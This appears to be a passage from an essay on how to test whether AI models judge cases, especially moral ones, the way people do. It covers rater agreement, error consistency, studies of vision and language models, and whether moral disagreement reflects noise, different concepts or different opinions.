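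Elangovan and colleagues also had each model answer every item 20 times, with a setting that makes its answers vary more. Sonnet's alpha with itself was still about 0.96, so when it contradicted five people who all agreed, it would usually have done so again. Measures like alpha aren't designed to detect such consistent errors, because they assume that raters are interchangeable and make largely random mistakes. Sonnet is an old model and the prompts weren't tuned for it, but newer models could have the same problem despite a good overall score.

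### Whether two judges err on the same cases

If people and a machine find the same cases difficult, their mistakes should coincide more often than chance would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. Suppose two judges are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the same cases. If their errors are unrelated, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

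c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 68% of cases. If the observed share is 84%, κ is 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image recognition. Ten people and a set of neural networks had to identify objects in altered pictures, such as silhouettes or photographs of one object with the texture of another. On the pictures with swapped textures, the average κ was .331 between two people and .068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The κ between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system was higher, at .711. The networks mostly made mistakes on different pictures from the ones people found hard.

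A high κ is weaker evidence that two systems use the same method than a low κ is that they use different ones. Geirhos and colleagues note that two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. The inspector might not mind a difference in method if the results were the same everywhere, but she sees only a sample of the results.

Error consistency also fails to detect the machine that misjudges secret harms. In that example, people's errors are independent, so κ between two people is 0. The machine is right on 85% of cases and each person on 80%, so by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 71% of cases. The actual figure is also 71%, so κ between the machine and a person is 0 too. Error consistency can distinguish a machine from people only if people share errors that the machine doesn't make.

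A low κ is poor evidence of strange errors when a machine is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people has to approach 0. For example, if a person is right on 75% of pictures and a machine on 97%, κ is only about 0.17 even when the person also makes every mistake the machine makes.

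"Harm" also has no answer key. If the inspector counted the majority's verdict as correct, she would record the minority's considered answers as errors.

### Recent results in vision

Recent image models vary widely in how closely their errors resemble people's. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses heavily distorted images, the error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Only one person saw each image, so these scores can't be compared with the error consistency between people.

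In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had used and compared the models with the same ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the average error consistency (κ) between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

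For the most accurate models, this gap must be partly an artefact of accuracy, because their κ has a low maximum, although Athreya and Malladi argue that it isn't one. The top four may also have been lucky, since they were picked from 45 models and 80 silhouettes is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that a model can be more accurate than people and make mistakes on much the same pictures as they do. The result can't be compared directly with the .068 for ResNet-50, which came from pictures with swapped textures.

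A model that resembled people on one task often didn't on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked which of three colours or objects was the odd one out, and how many series of coloured points a chart contained. The models' rankings on any two of the four tasks were weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62). The inspector could infer little about colours from a good match on silhouettes, and presumably even less about harm.

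Other comparisons suggest that some differences between models and people persist. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), models took six tests of how well people read charts. On all six, their patterns of errors matched people's far less closely than the human noise ceiling allows, though the models included GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models make fewer errors of every type when describing scenes. The one type that remained significant suggests that models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do. A model can therefore give the right description for the wrong reason, and a test would miss this unless it included images in which the two parts support different descriptions.

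### Recent results in language

The best evidence for human-like disagreement in models comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published studies and drew 100 texts from each. The three researchers classified the texts without discussing them and gave 13 language models the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Paid crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often.

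The models also tended to disagree with people on the texts that divided people. Some of this is unavoidable, because if three people split two to one, a model has to disagree with at least one of them. But the models also disagreed more with each other on these texts, which a split among people doesn't make unavoidable. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and rules rather than from something peculiar to machines.

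They suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. That would be an easy way to find borderline cases, but it would miss any case on which all the models make the same mistake. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this, because it reports that seemingly odd failures recurred across different models, though it also reports similarities between people's and models' errors on individual reasoning problems. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

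Language models often make the same mistakes as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model tested got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give about 33%. To tell whether the models' mistakes are fully human-like, we would need to know how often students who get a question wrong choose that same answer.

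People also make mistakes that models don't. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models formed plurals of invented words. Both sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", but only people made typing errors or replaced an invented word with a real one, such as "computer" for "fomputer". The models were similar to the machine in the first example, which gives the common verdict without random departures. Such models would tend to beat the human baseline for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

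People and models can make a similar mix of errors even when the causes differ. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models made different kinds of error on reasoning tasks in proportions similar to people's, but that the order of the material affected the models less, and less consistently, than it affected people.

### Tests that would expose a systematic difference

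The simplest test is to sort the cases by kind and compare agreement within each kind. In the earlier example, two people agree on 68% of the cases in which the victim never finds out, but the machine agrees with each person on only 20% of them. Even 15 such cases, each judged by several people, would probably reveal the fault, but only if the inspector thinks to sort the cases by whether the victim finds out.

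She could instead train a classifier to predict from a case's description whether the machine will disagree with most people. If the classifier succeeds on new cases, the disagreements have a pattern. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* uses a related method, with classifiers trained to tell people's errors from models' errors.

A pattern alone doesn't make the machine unlike people, since the Leuven students who accepted darts as a sport but not hiking also had one. The inspector should therefore run the same analysis on individual people and check whether any of them depart in the way the machine does. She should also look at the machine's agreement with each person separately. A machine that follows a 60% majority would agree with some people on all the contested cases and with the rest on none, and the 60% average doesn't show this.

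Giving the machine the same cases again in different words also helps. Departures that disappear are probably noise or a reaction to the wording, while those that remain are worth examining. To find out whether the machine fails on clear cases, she should use one group of people to decide which cases are clear and a second group for the comparison. Otherwise her comparison will be unfair in the same way as the one with Sonnet.

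Random samples are poor at finding rare faults, as with the tampered camera. To find one, the inspector can write pairs of cases that differ in a single feature and see whether the machine's answer changes as people's answers do. The results might look like this:

| Act | People who call it harm | Machine's probability of "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a diary whose owner finds out | 90% | 92% |
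| Reading a diary whose owner never finds out | 70% | 5% |

The first case alone would suggest an excellent match. The pair shows that the machine gives far more weight than people do to whether the owner finds out. The inspector can see this without knowing the correct answer to either case, but she has to suspect that the feature matters. To find such features, she can ask people who disagree with the machine for their reasons, then write new pairs that vary whatever they mention.

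## Whether moral disagreement is noise, a difference of meaning or a difference of opinion

Better tests can show the inspector which cases people disagree about, but what she should do about a disagreement depends on why they disagree. Suppose a warehouse pays Dan £16 an hour and Eve £14 for the same work, because Dan asked for more when the company hired him. Ana calls this unfair and Ben calls it fair.

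Ana and Ben's disagreement might be noise. If each leans only weakly one way and could say the opposite next week, the inspector can ask more people, or ask the same people more often, and average the answers. Or they might mean different things by "unfair". If Ana means that equal work gets unequal pay and Ben means that someone broke an agreement, both can be right, and the inspector has to choose whose concept the machine should use. They might also share a concept and hold different opinions. For example, both might mean that someone is worse off for no good reason, but disagree about whether failing to bargain is a good reason. In that case, a machine that gave Ben's answer would have as good a concept of "unfair" as one that gave Ana's.

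### How often people reverse a moral judgement

The most direct way to look for noise is to ask people the same questions again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a switch would send it into a room with one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the person should act, and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

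On average, 14% of ratings moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% for the gas. The average reversal covered more than half the scale. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, so about 75% stayed on the same side or at the midpoint. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students kept 88% of their answers about everyday categories over a month, but they had no midpoint to choose and many of their items were clear cases.

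The correlation is more informative about how much of the disagreement is noise. Participants' first and second ratings of a dilemma correlated at .66 on average. By the same rough calculation as for everyday categories, about two-thirds of the variance between people on a given day reflects lasting differences, and about a third is noise. Averaging each person's ratings over three sessions would cut the noise to about 15% of the variance but would not reduce the lasting differences.

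Dilemmas like these are artificial, but people's judgments about them don't seem unusually unstable. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found that responses to all three were similarly stable.

A changed answer isn't noise if the person had a reason to change it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session to check this. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a judgement once had about five times the odds of reversing it again, returning to their original side. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People don't always report accurately why they changed an answer, but together the two results suggest that most of the reversals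 weren't considered.

They are also weak evidence about concepts. Participants were asked whether someone *should* flip the switch, and a reversal gives little reason to think that a participant meant something else by "should" that week. More likely, she saw reasons on both sides and weighed them differently than before. People sometimes change their criteria, as some of the Leuven students seem to have done with fish, but six verdicts are too few to show which criterion someone is using.

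### Influences that push everyone the same way

Averaging cancels out errors that have no common direction, but some influences on moral judgement do have one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tried to eliminate this effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a case in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and another in which someone stops it by either pushing a person into its path or dropping a person through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad),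 diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Participants who read about pushing rated the two acts as equally bad 24% of the time if diverting came first and 45% if pushing came first.

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about other versions of the case. They took about twice as long, but the order affected their answers just as much. The effect was also as large among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem or who called themselves experts on it. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts equally rose from 26% to 56%.

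If a developer asked a thousand more philosophers the same questions in the same order, she would get a very precise estimate of a number that depends on her questionnaire. She could randomise the order if she knew that order matters, but there may be other influences she hasn't thought of. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of framing on the same people rather than on separate groups, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

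The order effect doesn't require any change of meaning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may judge the switch more harshly to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine is closer to a criterion than a verdict on a case is, and the order of the cases made little difference to philosophers' support for it (59% and 62%). But their 2012 experiment had found a 16-point gap, and in the later one philosophers' views on another principle depended on whether they had read about pushing or the trapdoor. These experiments therefore don't establish that principles are steadier than verdicts.

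About four in ten of the philosophers didn't endorse the doctrine in either order. Most of them knew it well, and they presumably understood the question. This looks more like a lasting difference of opinion than noise or a misunderstanding.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, describe something closer to a change in a concept. In their last experiment, 84 Harvard students acted as reviewers on an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated how acceptable the proposals were. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical throughout, and these students' standards didn't change. For the others, that share fell in steps to about 4%, and by the end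 they were rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than at the start.

Levari and colleagues say that the students' concept of "unethical" expanded. But the students pressed buttons marked "approve" and "reject", and nobody asked them whether a proposal was unethical. Some may have thought that a reviewer should reject a certain number of proposals, or may have become stricter about what to allow without changing what they meant by the word. The researchers' experiments with coloured dots are better evidence on this point, because the buttons were marked "blue" and "not blue". When blue dots became rare, people started to call purplish dots blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

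In both tasks, people's threshold seems to have shifted, though they were still most likely to reject the worst proposals. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the word. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when there are no yellow ones, but a police officer shouldn't count jaywalking as assault in a year with few assaults. "Unfair" could be either kind of word.

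This could easily produce disagreement between people who started with the same concept. If Ana moderates a website full of threats and Ben moderates one for gardeners, Ben may come to call some comments harmful that Ana would allow. If a company's labellers see less and less harmful material over time, its human baseline could drift in the same way. The company could detect the drift by having labellers judge the same few borderline comments at regular intervals.

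### What Ana and Ben might share

None of this explains the disagreement that lasts. If Ana and Ben still disagree about Eve's pay after a month, and regardless of order, they may have different concepts, or they may share one concept and have different opinions about it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two.

In 1956, W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested". People use these concepts to praise things that have several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs. Gallie thought such a dispute could go on forever without either side being confused. Fair pay fits this description quite well, since people weigh effort, results, need and agreements differently. Replacing "fair" with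 two words, "fair-A" and "fair-B", would also not satisfy Ana and Ben, because each wants the approval that comes with the word "fair".

Gallie saw that this could describe two concepts that happen to share a name, so he also required that the rivals look back to a common example whose authority they all accept. The inspector could check for such an example by asking Ana and Ben for their clearest case of fairness. If both describe two workers who get the same wage for the same shift, they are arguing about how to extend one example. If Ana describes a family dividing a meal and Ben describes two traders keeping a bargain, they may never have shared a concept.

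John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), looked for the shared part in a very general description. He thought people with different conceptions of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but disagree about what counts as "arbitrary" and "proper". On this account, Ana and Ben share the concept of fairness but disagree about whether bargaining is an arbitrary reason to pay Dan more. A conception in Rawls's sense is a worked-out interpretation that someone could defend in argument, whereas Ana's conception, in the sense used here, may be only the way she sorts cases.

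Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction to instructions. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly probably has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean to limit them to what those examples imply. If they later persuaded him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had ruled it out all along. He has given them the concept of fairness and left them to find the best conception of it. A developer who tells a system to set wages fairly must also choose whether she means the concept or her own conception. If she means the concept, the system may reject her examples, and she has to trust its reasons. If she means her conception, she has made her own view the standard for everyone whose wages the system sets.

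A concept this thin doesn't exclude much. A machine could treat fairness as ruling out arbitrary distinctions and still not count eye colour as an arbitrary ground for a pay rise. It would share Rawls's concept but be useless for setting wages. So even if humans disagree only about conceptions, a developer wants a machine to share more than the concept.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons approached the matter with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, adapted from Putnam's story about the planet where "water" refers to XYZ. Suppose that people's use of moral words on Earth ultimately tracks which acts have the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it tracks which acts follow certain duties, perhaps because people there feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. On both planets, people use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do and to criticise one another.

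If moral words worked like "water", the two peoples would mean different things by "wrong" and have nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons thought this was plainly wrong, and that we would say the two peoples disagree about morality. They concluded that the property people track with a word does not determine whether it means "wrong". The word's role in guiding choices and criticism seems to matter more. By this standard, Ana and Ben disagree even if her use of "unfair" tracks outcomes and his tracks agreements, as long as both use the word to decide which pay arrangements to oppose.

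The argument depends on an intuition about a strange case, and that intuition can be explained another way. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word, because they may be arguing about how to use it. Two people who dispute whether a racehorse is an athlete may know the same facts about the horse. If Ana and Ben's dispute is like this, they have different concepts, but it still matters who wins, because laws and company policies contain the word "unfair".

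Yudkowsky's account, in essays on ethics from 2008, depends more on the speaker's values. He thinks a word like "should" refers to a standard that a person's values determine, and that this standard is too complicated for anyone to write down, so people can be wrong about it. On this view, a machine that wants only paperclips and a machine that wants only pencils don't disagree about anything and are just doing different things. He advises against thinking of other people this way. He thinks two humans who argue about what is right are usually trying to describe much the same standard, and at least one of them has made a mistake. He would even say this of an argument with a psychopath who, if he knew all the facts, would choose to take a pill that made him care about others.

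This makes the difference between meaning and opinion depend on where people would end up after reflection, which nobody has observed. Ana and Ben have been discussing the same thing if they would eventually agree about Eve's pay, but they may have meant different things if they would never agree, and they could not tell this from today's conversation. Horgan and Timmons's account has the advantage here, because the inspector can observe how people use a word.

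The two accounts differ most about machines. Suppose a paperclip maximiser labels plans "wrong" whenever they waste wire, and avoids those plans. The word guides its choices, so Horgan and Timmons's argument gives some reason to say that it disagrees with people about what is wrong. But their twin humans also feel guilt and argue with each other, and it isn't clear how much of that the argument needs. Yudkowsky would say that the machine has attached our word to something else. The inspector would predict the same plans under either description, but the descriptions suggest different remedies. People can reason with somebody who is mistaken about a shared subject, whereas a paperclip maximiser that fully understood the case for fair wages would have no motive to act on it.

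### How models do when people split

A model that has learned both a shared concept and the range of people's opinions about it should do well on clear cases and recognise when a case divides people. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgements, each calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers put every dilemma to ten language models as many times as people had judged it, and compared the models' shares of "acceptable" answers with people's.

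The best individual models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel that mixed several models was off by 22. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models often gave the same answer every time, usually "acceptable".

Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. Chance also contributes, since two random groups of 32 people would differ by about 10 points on an evenly divided dilemma. The result therefore shows that models are too decisive on divided cases, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand those cases. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because people judged the original posts while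 the models judged versions that another model had rewritten to disguise their source. The rewriting could have removed details that divided people.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave, sorting the values they mentioned into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people. When the researchers prompted models with random sets of the values that people cite on a topic, the match with human judgements improved by 64%. This suggests that the models could represent a wider range of opinions than they usually expressed.

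*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study that found the same decisiveness. Large models broadly shared people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but held them almost without exception, whereas people's preferences were graded. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models' moral judgements were further from the average American's, though it compared them with only one sample of Americans.

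Different models don't always give the same answer, either. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. DeepSeek V3 repeated its own verdict on 87% of them and the most consistent model did so on 96%, but pairs of models agreed only 71% of the time on average. As with people, the gap between self-consistency and agreement suggests lasting differences between the models.

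Differences in moral judgment don't all come from different criteria. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) reports that models judged closely related cases inconsistently even when instructed to follow a single ethical theory, with an inconsistency rate of 78% in the most extreme setting. The experiment covered only a few scenarios, but it shows that a model given one criterion may still apply it inconsistently.

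A model can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for most kinds of case, pick their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three annotators on 88% to 89% of cases, and two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other measures agreement between individuals. If pairs of annotators agree 88% of the time, the typical annotator is in the majority on about 94% of cases. That figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote helps to make the majority, but it suggests that the models were somewhat below the human level.

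The reasons matched less well. For everyday moral cases, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles that two judges both picked, divided by the number that either picked. The overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On questions of justice, such as whether someone deserved what they expected, two people gave the same reason 73% of the time, and a person and a model 65%. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the weaker open models included in these averages. In the everyday cases, people who usually agreed about what was wrong often disagreed about why, so people can use different criteria and still reach the same verdict.

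One way to reveal such a difference is to alter a case and see whose answers change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added one of three things: an explicit benefit, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie, such as making the hostages the reader's own family. The additions shifted all 22 models' answers toward breaking the rule on average. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models, while personal ties had the largest effect on the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same broad category as people's (for the rule, against it or undecided) on 65% of the original dilemmas, compared with only 35% for OpenHermes, a small open model. Yet OpenHermes's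 shifts were closer to people's for two of the three changes.

This comparison has little human data behind it. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma, so only about 33 people would have judged each version if the researchers spread them evenly. An estimate of how far people shifted on a single dilemma would then typically be wrong by about 12 points, and the average shifts were only 8 to 12 points. The design is better than the data so far, because it tests what a judge responds to as well as which side she takes.

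### Observations that would separate the three readings

The inspector can apply the same idea to people who disagree, but she would need to ask them more than once and in more than one way. Each of the three readings (noise, a difference of meaning or a difference of opinion) predicts something different about the dispute over Eve's pay.

| What the inspector does | If it is noise | If it is a difference of meaning | If it is a difference of opinion |
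|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again on other days, in a different order | Answers change with no lasting pattern | Each side keeps its answer | Each side keeps its answer |
| Gives everyone the same facts | Answers still waver | The disagreement remains | It ends if the opinions were about the facts, and otherwise remains |
| Asks without using the word "unfair" | Answers still waver | The disagreement disappears | The disagreement remains |

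The last step comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2011 proposed a test for merely verbal disputes: ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. The inspector could ask Ana and Ben whether the company should raise Eve's wage, whether Eve has grounds for complaint and whether Dan did anything wrong. If they agree on all of these, they were only using "unfair" differently.

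Suppose 40 of her hundred people call the arrangement fair. Ten of them go back and forth between sessions. Five believed that Dan works nights, and change their answer when they learn he doesn't. Fifteen mean only that the company broke no agreement, and say it should raise Eve's wage. The last ten know the facts, keep their answer and think Eve should go on earning £14. She can average the first group's answers and correct the second group's mistake. For the third, she should record what they mean by "fair". Only the last ten disagree with the others about what to do, so reporting a split of sixty to forty would greatly exaggerate the conflict. She would also have to put the sixty through the same steps, and some of their answers would change too.

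The steps won't always separate people this clearly. Discussing what "unfair" means may change someone's opinion as well as reveal it. Chalmers recognised that banning words also has a limit. Once the inspector has replaced "unfair" with "should raise her wage", Ana and Ben could still mean different things by "should", and there may be no simpler word to replace it with. This is where Horgan and Timmons disagree with Yudkowsky, and collecting more verdicts about wages won't show who is right.

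She can still check which reasons each side accepts as relevant. Suppose she tells Ben that the company turned down every woman who asked for more. If he takes this as a challenge to his view that the arrangement was fair, he and Ana are probably using the same concept and weighing bargaining differently. If he replies that Eve signed a contract and nothing else could matter, he probably has a different concept. She could give the machine the same fact and see whether its verdict and plans change.

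No study described here takes the same people through all of these steps. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their questions but didn't clarify any terms, and Russo and colleagues used comments that people had posted once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that most surveys of preferences for use in AI ask each question only once, so they can't show whether people would answer differently on another occasion. A developer with labels from such a survey knows how many people called something unfair, but not how many would say so again or what they meant by "unfair".
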